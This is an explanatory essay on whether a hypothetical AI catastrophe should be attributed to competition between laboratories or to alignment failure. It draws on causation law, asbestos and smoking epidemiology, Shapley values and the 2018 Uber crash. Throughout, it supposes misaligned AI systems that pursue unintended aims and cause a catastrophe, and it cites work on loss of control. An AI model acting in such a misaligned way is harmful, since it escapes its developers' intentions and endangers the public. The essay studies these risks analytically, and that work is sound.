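# Attributing an AI Catastrophe to Competition or to Alignment Failure

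## The question: one catastrophe with two possible labels

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually first sort it into kinds. One kind is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for reasons that lie in the system or its training. Misalignment risk is the chance that such a system's actions cause a catastrophe. Another much-discussed danger is competition between developers. Rival companies or states have reason to move faster, or spend less on safety, than they would without rivals, a pressure usually called race dynamics. The first problem is mostly one for engineers and the second mostly one for regulators and diplomats. But a single disaster can involve both, and then it is not obvious which label to give it.

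### The two-laboratory case

In the simplest case, two AI laboratories are close rivals, each building a system far more powerful than any before it. Researchers at both know that two years of safety work would align their system. Either laboratory would do the full two years if it had no competitor, but each fears that the other will finish first, so each does only one year and hopes that is enough. One laboratory then releases its system, which is misaligned and causes a catastrophe.

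The worry is familiar inside the industry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue that the United States and China, by striving to be first, risk a race to the bottom on safety practices and with it the loss of human control.

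The economist Li Gan (2026) comes closest to formalizing the question in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing one hazard of catastrophe, which Gan reads as misalignment. If they race, they pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months. A common limit on how much computing power each may put into research would extend that stretch to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative (the 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from a published scenario), but they show how the same technical danger can be far more or less likely to cause a catastrophe depending on the pace of development.

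A structural cause is a feature of the situation, such as incentives, that makes harmful choices likely even from competent and well-meaning actors. Race dynamics are one example. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates how these incentives can work. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the prize may well not be worth that. But if the competitor is rushing, rushing too is both safer and more rewarding, so each side rushes because it expects the other to.

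Structural risk is risk that people attribute mainly to structural causes. Authors disagree on whether it is a separate category or a way of looking at any risk. The second view goes back to the "structural perspective" that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

### Why both labels fit

In the two-laboratory case, the race and the misalignment are part of the same causal chain. Fear of the rival led one laboratory to skip a year of work, which left its system misaligned, and that system did the damage. The outcome can accurately be called a misalignment catastrophe, after the cause nearest the harm, or a structural one, after an earlier cause.

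Published classifications differ on where the case belongs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists AI races and rogue AIs as separate entries among its four sources of catastrophe, so the case fits under both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction and have no entry for competition between developers, so the case would be a malfunction. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, instead argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He says that even the classic stories of runaway AI are full of races and of teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

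The puzzle depends on an assumption about alignment difficulty, that is, how much work, and of what kind, it takes to make a powerful AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Write *n* for the years of safety work the system needs, *r* for the years a laboratory spends when it has a rival, and *c* for the years it would spend without one. The race is the reason the system came out misaligned only if

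*r* < *n* ≤ *c*.

In the standard case, *r* is 1, *n* is 2 and *c* is at least 2. If alignment were automatic, *n* would be zero and there would be no safety work to skip, though a race might still do harm in other ways. If alignment needed thirty years of work and an unhurried laboratory would have stopped after five, the system would have been misaligned with or without the rival. If alignment is impossible, no value of *c* is large enough. Rivalry could still explain why anyone built the system, but that is a different complaint from saying that somebody skipped the work. For this reason, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that grades the problem from automatic to impossible, recommends making sure the leading projects have time only when the difficulty falls in the middle of that range.

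In another essay, Carlsmith makes the same split in more general terms. He writes that nature sets how hard the problem is (*n* in the notation above), while how competently civilization responds (*r*) is much more up to us, and that the chance of failure depends on how the two combine. Since the shortfall depends on both, it makes little sense to ask which one "really" caused it.

### Cause, prevention and blame

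Choosing between "misalignment" and "structural" is difficult partly because the choice is used to answer three different questions: what caused the catastrophe, what would have prevented it, and who is to blame. Lawyers have long had to distinguish these questions, and their vocabulary helps.

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure was a but-for cause, and neither had to be the sole cause or even the main one. In the two-laboratory case, the laboratories would have done the second year without the rivalry, and the release would have been harmless without the misalignment. Both labels therefore pass the but-for test,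 which gives no reason to prefer either.

The test also accepts many things that nobody would call a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of the Spanish Armada, which by this test lost partly because no Martian spaceships came to help it. Their help would have prevented the defeat, but no historian would call its absence a cause. The same problem arises, less absurdly, with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a catastrophe as having to get past several protective barriers, such as evaluation, governance and containment, any one of which could stop it if it worked well enough. Good containment might have saved everyone in the two-laboratory case, but weak containment doesn't explain why the system was misaligned or why the laboratories hurried. Someone choosing where to intervene may therefore reasonably pick a point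 that would barely feature in an explanation of what went wrong.

Courts also require a proximate cause, one closely enough connected to the harm to support liability. The term has no precise definition. Judges speak of causes that are direct, foreseeable or not too remote, which mean different things. The encyclopedia's example is a stabbing victim who refuses medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she will die without it. Did the attacker cause her death? Her refusal was a but-for cause of it, as was the stabbing, but it would be odd to blame her for being stabbed, so a person can be a cause of a harm without being to blame for it. Writers on AI risk often use "proximate cause" more loosely, to mean the last step before the harm. In that sense, the misaligned system is always the proximate cause in a case like this one, but this describes only its place in the sequence and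 has no bearing on liability.

Overdetermination is the hardest of these ideas for the but-for test. An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it, so removing any one of them would not prevent it. For example, two fires might join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the house to burn down, a conclusion that courts reject as absurd.

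In a variant of the standard case, the second laboratory was a month away from releasing its own system, which was just as misaligned. If the first laboratory alone had held back, the catastrophe would still have happened a month later, but it is hard to see why that should clear it of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Anglo-American law treats a similar case, in which one fire destroys a house before a second fire can reach it. The law does not clear the person responsible for the first fire, and it does not hold the person responsible for the second liable for the house. Treating the second laboratory the same way is uncomfortable, because both laboratories made the same choice for the same reason, only a month apart.

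Liability may also depend on whether the wrong is described as an act or an omission. When two culpable people each do something that would have been enough to cause the harm, courts hold both liable. But when each fails to do something, and either failure would have been enough, courts mostly hold neither liable, even if both had a duty to act. Releasing an unsafe system is an act, while skipping the second year of work looks more like an omission, so it seems the same conduct could fall under either pattern, depending on which part a lawyer stressed.

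The extra month also affects how the catastrophe is classified. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several parties and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The catastrophe looks structural if a second system was a month behind, because aligning the first would not have been enough to prevent it. Without that second system, aligning the first would have been enough, so the same actions by the first laboratory and the same failure of its system look like plain misalignment.

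### What depends on the label

The choice of label matters beyond taxonomy because it can influence whom people hold responsible and which risks appear largest.

Each side argues that the other's label excuses the developers. Krueger objects to filing such catastrophes under "accident", the traditional heading for misalignment, because the word absolves developers who should have known better and, in some cases, almost certainly did. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the post that the words have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. Steven Byrnes, also in the comments, wanted to keep "accident" for every bad outcome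 of an AI doing what its designers never wanted, however reckless they had been. Under that definition, calling a catastrophe an accident would not imply that the developers were blameless, but only readers who knew the definition would understand this.

Shah's worry seems more serious in the two-laboratory case, because each laboratory would want to use the race as an excuse afterwards. But the misalignment label can also excuse people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility", and its misalignment category covers harms that the AI system generates despite good human intentions. That wording conflates cause with blame, and it leaves little room to blame directors who knew that the safety work was half done.

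To illustrate the effect on rankings, suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 6 percent to catastrophes of the two-laboratory type, 3 percent to misalignment catastrophes with no race behind them, and 2 percent to catastrophes from racing with no misalignment, such as a war. The analyst treats these as mutually exclusive, so the total is 11 percent.

| Where the shared 6 percent goes | Misalignment | Racing | Sum |
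| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment only | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Racing only | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Both | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The first two rows give opposite rankings from the same beliefs about the world. The third is fair to both causes, but its columns sum to more than the total risk, which is a problem only if someone adds them. Experts do change their scores for this sort of reason. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one participant reported updating their scores for competitive dynamics because they thought quite severe harms, including catastrophes from cutting corners on safety, "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics".

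One way to avoid the double counting is to treat the race as a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of other harms, instead of ranking it alongside misalignment as a separate harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) leans toward this view, arguing that race dynamics raise the chances of all kinds of risk, so reducing them should help with all of those risks. But classifying the race as a risk factor does not show how much of the danger would go away if the racing stopped, which funders and governments often want to know.

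Even a complete model may not give a single answer to that question. Gan splits the pressure to race into two forces: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the hazard it creates. Both are aspects of competition, and the underlying danger of misalignment stays in the model throughout. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent, which implies a share below 40 percent when it is removed second. The order matters because the two forces multiply. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the hazard, so every private gain from speed, including the prize, weighs three times as heavily against it. Removing the contest therefore has much less effect once each laboratory has to count the whole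 hazard.

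## Dividing blame between two causes: smoking, asbestos and a race between laboratories

For decades, epidemiologists have studied causes that multiply each other's effects. Their stock example is lung cancer in men who smoked and also breathed asbestos dust at work. The two exposures together do much more harm than the sum of what each does alone, which statisticians call an interaction. The example is useful here because the data are real and because two industries might have to pay for the harm.

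### Workers who smoked and breathed asbestos

In 1982 and 1983, a screening programme in Telemark County, Norway, asked men about their smoking and about asbestos at work. Of those with neither exposure, 0.12 percent had lung cancer. The rate was 0.67 percent for asbestos alone, 0.95 percent for smoking alone and 4.51 percent for both. Compared with the 0.12 percent baseline, asbestos alone adds 0.55 percentage points and smoking alone adds 0.83, so adding the two effects predicts an increase of 1.38 points for men with both exposures. The actual increase was 4.39 points, and the remaining 3.01 points are the interaction between the two causes.

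These rates describe groups, but a court has to judge the case of one man who smoked, worked with asbestos and has lung cancer. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to apply group data to such a case. It considers whether a person would get cancer in each of four situations: with neither exposure, with smoking only, with asbestos only, and with both. There are 16 possible patterns of outcomes, or causal types. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, only six types remain. People of one of these types never get cancer, so no patient belongs to it. Luo and colleagues estimate how common the other five are among patients with both exposures.

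| Causal type | When he gets cancer | Share of these patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both needed | Only if he smokes and works with asbestos | 71.01% |
| Smoking only | Whenever he smokes | 14.16% |
| Asbestos only | Whenever he works with asbestos | 7.84% |
| Either enough | If he does one or the other, or both | 4.35% |
| Neither needed | In every version | 2.64% |

The 71 percent estimate is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Each man can be observed under only one of the four combinations of smoking and asbestos exposure, so the Norwegian rates alone only narrow the "both needed" share to between 66.66 and 78.85 percent. To get a single number, Luo and colleagues added simulated data on body weight. But even the low end of the range is two thirds, so it seems that in most of these cases, avoiding either exposure would have prevented the cancer.

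The but-for shares add up to 164 percent because the "both needed" patients count toward both. The 85 percent share for smoking consists of the "both needed" and "smoking only" patients, who would have stayed healthy without smoking. The 79 percent share for asbestos consists of the "both needed" and "asbestos only" patients, who would have stayed healthy without asbestos. Both shares can be calculated from the group rates, without simulated data, since the risk falls from 4.51 percent to 0.67 percent without smoking and to 0.95 percent without asbestos. Each is a correct attributable share, meaning the fraction of the risk that would disappear if that cause were removed and the other stayed.

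Many causes can contribute to the same case of a disease, so the total of the shares attributed to them has no upper limit. Even experts have overlooked this. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, recall an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40 percent of cancer to occupational exposures. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that there wasn't 40 percent left. The estimate might have been wrong, but not for that reason, since the critics were assuming that each case has only one cause. It would be the same mistake to think that if misalignment accounts for 90 percent of the risk of an AI catastrophe, competition between developers can account for at most 10 percent.

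A court dividing damages, however, needs shares that total no more than 100 percent. Luo and colleagues propose that a company pay in full for patients whose cancer depended on its product alone, half where both products were needed or either was enough, and nothing for patients who would have had cancer anyway. The text of their worked example mistakenly charges the asbestos company for the 14.16 percent of cases that the table lists as smoking-only. The table matches the article's main results and is more plausible, since smoking alone is more dangerous than asbestos alone in the Norwegian data. Using the table, the tobacco company's share is 51.84 percent and the asbestos company's is 45.52 percent. Neither company pays for the remaining 2.64 percent.

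An overlapping team showed in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) that this rule doesn't need the simulated body weights. The group rates leave only the number of "either enough" patients undetermined. Raising that number by one also raises "both needed" by one and lowers "smoking only" and "asbestos only" by one each. The tobacco company then owes two more half shares and one fewer full share, so its bill stays the same, as does the asbestos company's. The rates alone give 51.77 percent for smoking and 45.57 percent for asbestos, almost the same as before.

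### The same sums for a race

In the AI case, the two exposures are a race between laboratories and a hard alignment problem. The problem is easy if a hurried laboratory can usually solve it in time, and hard if solving it takes about as long as an unhurried laboratory would spend. The probabilities of catastrophe below are invented, and only their pattern matters.

| | No race | Race |
| --- | --- | --- |
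| Easy problem | 1% | 3% |
| Hard problem | 5% | 40% |

Suppose the world is in the bottom right corner, with a race, a hard problem and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Ending the race would cut the risk to 5 percent, a reduction of 87.5 percent. Making the problem easy would cut it to 3 percent, a reduction of 92.5 percent. A governance researcher who attributes nearly all the danger to racing and an alignment researcher who attributes nearly all of it to the difficulty of alignment would both be right, even though the two shares add up to 180 percent.

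The causal types carry over too. If neither a race nor a hard problem ever prevents a catastrophe, these numbers imply that between 82.5 and 87.5 percent of the catastrophes in that corner needed both. That is a bigger assumption here than it was for asbestos, because a race could prevent some catastrophes, for example if a careful developer hurries to beat a reckless one. In their June paper, Luo and colleagues also assume that neither factor affects the other, but a race might push laboratories toward kinds of systems that are harder to align. The example ignores both possibilities.

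The world in the example carries 39 more points of risk than the top left corner, where there is no race and the problem is easy. The race accounts for either 35 of those points or 2, depending on whether it is removed before or after the difficulty. Removing the race first lowers the risk by 35 points, from 40 to 5, and removing the difficulty then lowers it by only 4 more. Removing the difficulty first lowers the risk by 37 points, which leaves 2 for the race. Gan's model of three laboratories also had this property, though both forces in that model were parts of the competition.

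One solution is to average each cause's contribution over both orders. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this in the 1950s as a way of dividing what a group of players earns together, and the average is now called the Shapley value. For the race it is the average of 35 and 2, or 18.5 points. For difficulty it is the average of 4 and 37, or 20.5 points. Together they add up to the full 39 points.

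A second calculation gives the same numbers and shows more clearly what the averaging does. The race alone adds 2 points to the 1 percent baseline, and difficulty alone adds 4. Together they add 39, so 33 points come from their interaction. The Shapley split assigns each cause the points it adds alone plus half of the 33. With two causes, this is the same rule that Luo and colleagues apply to the two companies, and putting the race numbers into their June formula also gives 18.5 and 20.5.

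### Why half each?

The division of blame therefore depends on whether the race and the difficulty should each get half of the 33 points. There is a decent case for an equal split. If a catastrophe needed both causes, neither had any effect without the other, so no fact about what happened justifies giving one a larger share. An equal split also makes the shares add up to the right total and avoids an arbitrary choice about which cause to count first. The race's 18.5 points are also how much a race would add to the risk, on average, for someone who thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard.

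But that reading partly concedes the point, because the problem in the example is known to be hard. Having no reason to favour either cause is also different from having a reason to treat them equally. In their June paper, Luo and colleagues try three other rules on the Norwegian data. One reserves part of the responsibility for the patient's background vulnerability, which leaves smoking with 32.55 percent. Another weights smoking more heavily and assigns it 61 to 62 percent. The third weights workplace exposure more heavily, on the view that negligent exposure of workers is worse than smoking, and assigns asbestos 56 to 57 percent. The medical facts are identical in every version. Luo and colleagues say that choosing the rule is beyond the scope of their paper, which is reasonable, but it means the mathematics can't determine who owes more.

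The ranking in the race example is even easier to reverse. Difficulty comes out ahead of the race by 2 points, entirely because it accounts for 4 points alone and the race accounts for 2. Assigning more than about 53 percent of the interaction to the race puts the race ahead. With a 60–40 division, for example, the race is responsible for 21.8 points and difficulty for 17.2.

Relisting the causes has a similar effect. If each of the two laboratories hurried only because the other did, an analyst could reasonably replace "the race" with two causes, one laboratory's hurry and the other's. The 33 points now depend on three causes acting together, so the Shapley rule gives each of them 11. The two laboratories' hurry is then responsible for 24 points in total and difficulty for 15, although only the list of causes has changed.

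If the purpose is blame, the equal split has a more basic problem. Tobacco and asbestos companies can both be made to pay damages, but the difficulty of alignment is a fact about computer science and can't be held responsible for anything. It is therefore odd to say that the laboratories are responsible for only 18.5 points because the difficulty is responsible for the rest. A sensible division would be between the people involved, such as the two laboratories, their investors and the governments that could have stepped in, and the race-versus-difficulty split would not help with that.

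### Bricks, mortar and yellow chickens

Some authors think it is a mistake to look for the right shares at all. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 and reprinted in 2006. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. When causes interact, Lewontin concludes, "it becomes conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to their parts in a single event (Lewontin, 2006).

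In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. That question has a good answer because one law gives the force due to the particle's mass, another gives the force due to its charge, and the total force is their sum. A corn plant's height can't be divided this way between genes and soil, because the genes don't produce some amount of height on their own, to which the soil then adds more.

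It matters, then, whether the contribution of one cause depends on the presence of the other. In the race example, if the risk with both causes had been 7 percent instead of 40, the race would have added 2 points and difficulty 4, whether or not the other cause was present, and everyone could agree on the shares. At 40 percent, the race adds 2 points without difficulty and 35 with it, so it is like the mortar.

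Geneticists often compare many cases instead of one, asking how much of the variation in a trait across a population goes with variation in genes. Lewontin objects that this changes the question, and that the answer depends on the population. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will see the trait in only one strain, and will correctly call it genetic in that flock. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will correctly attribute the trait to diet in that flock.

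Something like this may explain part of the disagreement between alignment researchers and governance researchers. People who treat competition as fixed, and compare technical approaches that are easier or harder to make safe, will see disasters vary with the approach. Disasters will seem to vary with rivalry instead if people take the technology as given and compare laboratories with and without rivals. The two groups could agree about every number in the table above and still disagree about the "main" cause, because each holds fixed what the other varies.

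Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable. Each condition in the set is a component cause. The set can't produce the outcome without it, but it does nothing by itself, and other sets might produce the same outcome without it. Their everyday example is a light switch. People think of the switch as the cause of the light coming on because it is usually the last thing to change, although the bulb, the wiring and the power supply are just as necessary. In the standard case, the set would include a problem that takes two years to solve, a laboratory that stopped after one, a decision to release, and containment too weak to hold the system. The misaligned system's behaviour is a bit like the switch because it comes last and gets the attention.

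This account also explains why a cause can seem strong in one place and weak in another. The race always makes laboratories stop alignment work early, but how much harm results depends on how common the other components are. The same racing would look like a minor risk if most alignment problems turned out to be easy, and like a disaster if most were hard.

So Lewontin and Sober seem right that there is no correct way to divide the 33 points. The usual reply is that somebody has to divide them anyway.

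### Do courts and budgets need a split?

Courts face this problem on a large scale. Luo and colleagues note in their January paper that asbestos litigation in the United States has involved more than 8,000 defendants and 700,000 claimants. They also quote Michael Wills, a British member of parliament, as saying that when constituents had worked with asbestos for several employers, "no one can identify which of them it is". Refusing to divide liability because causation is philosophically unclear would treat these people badly.

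However, the law has ways to compensate victims that don't require causal shares. One common test is whether an exposure at least doubled the risk, meaning that its attributable share is at least one half. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, asbestos at work had raised the victim's risk of mesothelioma by only about 18 percent compared with background exposure, an attributable share of about 15 percent. The court still held the employer liable for all of the harm because the exposure had materially increased the risk. American courts often apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover everything from any wrongdoer who can pay. The wrongdoers may then argue about how much each of them owes. A conventional split, such as equal shares, is useful for settling this, and its fairness doesn't depend on measuring how much harm each one caused.

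The Shapley split can be a misleading guide to budgets. Suppose a funder follows the 18.5 and 20.5 points and divides its money almost evenly between slowing the race and making alignment easier. Suppose the full budget would completely solve either problem, while half would have an even chance of doing so. With the money divided, all four cells of the table are equally likely, and the average risk is 12.25 percent. Spending everything on slowing the race would leave a risk of 5 percent, and spending everything on alignment would leave 3 percent.

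Real funding rarely works like that. The first few million usually buy more than the last few, and nobody knows in advance whether any amount of money would solve either problem. Both are good reasons to spread the money around, but they concern costs and odds of success, which the Shapley value doesn't measure. A funder should want to know how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk, given what everyone else is already doing. For that purpose, the overlapping shares of 87.5 and 92.5 percent are more useful than the Shapley shares, because they show that solving either problem would remove most of the danger.

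### When either laboratory would have been enough

In the cases so far, the main causes have needed each other. In a case of overdetermination, each cause is enough alone. Suppose both laboratories release misaligned systems on the same day, and either system would have caused the catastrophe by itself. As with the two fires that join, removing only one would not have prevented the catastrophe, so neither laboratory is a cause under the but-for test. The same is true of the two companies in the 4.35 percent of cancer cases where either exposure was enough, so those cases are in neither company's but-for share.

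The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the best-known repair in a 1985 article, *Causation in Tort Law*. Under Wright's NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. For one laboratory, such a set could contain its release, the flaw in its system and the lack of any defence that could stop the system, but not the other laboratory's release. This set is sufficient for a catastrophe, but would not be without the first laboratory's release, so that release was a cause. The same reasoning shows that the other laboratory's release was also a cause. The test excludes irrelevant facts, such as a laboratory's choice of office furniture, because a sufficient set that included them would still be sufficient without them. Rothman and Greenland's component causes work in the same way.

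In the variant where the rival was still a month from release, the NESS test gives a different result. The laboratory that released its system is still a cause, but the rival isn't, because a release that never happened can't belong to a set of conditions that were actually present. Similarly, the law doesn't treat a second fire as a cause of a house's destruction if it arrives after the house has already burned down.

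The NESS test only sorts things into causes and non-causes. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted something that comes in degrees. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, yet it would be strange to say that nobody's vote helped. So they ask how many other things would have had to be different before this one became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is

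1/(*k* + 1).

In the 6–5 election *k* is zero, so each supporter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters would have had to switch, so the degree is 1/6.

If two laboratories release on the same day and either release would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, each release becomes decisive only if the other laboratory holds back. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each laboratory has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With five such laboratories, four have to hold back before the fifth's release is decisive, so each has a degree of 1/5. If the catastrophe had instead required both of two laboratories to release, each release would already be decisive, and each laboratory would have a degree of 1.

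| Situation | But-for cause | NESS cause | Degree of responsibility | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two laboratories, both releases needed | Yes | Yes | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two laboratories, either enough | No | Yes | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Five laboratories, any one enough | No | Yes | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |

The top row shows that these degrees can add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. The measure can therefore distinguish two cases that the equal split treats alike: two laboratories whose systems were harmless apart, and two whose systems were each deadly alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the laboratories a higher degree in the first case, because either one could have prevented all the harm by holding back.

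The measure is less clear when one laboratory is ahead of the other. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero. Suzy's is 1 if the model allows a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if it doesn't. The equivalent scenario for the laboratories is that the rival releases an equally misaligned system and nothing bad happens. That seems too convenient to allow, so 1/2 is probably the better figure for the laboratory that released first.

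A more serious worry is that each laboratory's responsibility shrinks as the number of reckless laboratories grows. It is 1/2 with one rival and 1/5 with four, although each laboratory's conduct is the same. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often does not reduce a wrongdoer's liability when there are other wrongdoers. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. That seems right, because the number measures how close one laboratory was to being able to prevent the catastrophe alone, and a laboratory that was far from able to do so can still have behaved disgracefully.

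People's judgements of responsibility do seem to follow something like this measure, though. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of group members who had counted triangles together. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple but-for rule or a rule based on how far off each person's count had been. If people judge AI companies the same way, a crowded race may lead them to hold each company less responsible, whatever the courts decide.

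Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the directors of one laboratory thought there was a 20 percent chance that a single year of safety work would leave their system dangerously misaligned, and felt sure that their rival was about to release a system with the same flaw. Their degree of blame is 20 percent of 1/2, or 0.1. If the tests they skipped would have raised their estimate to 80 percent, judging them by what they ought to have known gives 0.4. Chockler and Halpern point out that lawyers often argue for this standard. But if the directors had trusted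 their rival to hold back, the original 0.1 would have been 0.2, so on this measure a laboratory's blame for the same conduct is halved when it expects its rival to release a flawed system too.

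## A self-driving car kills a pedestrian: the Uber crash of 2018

The race between laboratories is invented, but a real death raised many of the same questions. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors and cameras recorded the crash in detail, so there is little dispute about the order of events, but people still disagreed about the cause.

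### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them. The NTSB does not assign fault.

The car was a Volvo to which Uber's self-driving unit had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the system made a mistake. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first picked up Herzberg.

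| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
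| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. It therefore processed Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could still predict such a crossing from someone's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

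The software registered a coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it without braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second in such emergencies before braking or warning the driver. The company said it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the car could still avoid a crash after the pause by braking within the limit, it would brake up to that limit. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though braking harder would have softened the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

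The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but that system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

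Vasquez was alone because Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months earlier. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

### Everyone names a different cause

Suspicion first fell on the technology. Four days after the crash, *Experts* (Krisher and Billeaud, 2018) reported two specialists' view that the sensors should have spotted Herzberg and the computers should have braked. One of them, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, did not blame the technology alone. Stanford CIS's *Experts say self-driving Uber should've spotted pedestrian in deadly crash* quotes him as saying the video suggested failures by Uber, its automated system and its safety driver. In May, *Uber Reportedly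 Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Crash* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that the software had detected her but decided it didn't need to react right away.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of safeguards against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

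Prosecutors also charged the driver rather than Uber. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. There, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons, and sent the case back. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records a guilty plea to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Newsday (2023) reported a sentence of three years' supervised probation.

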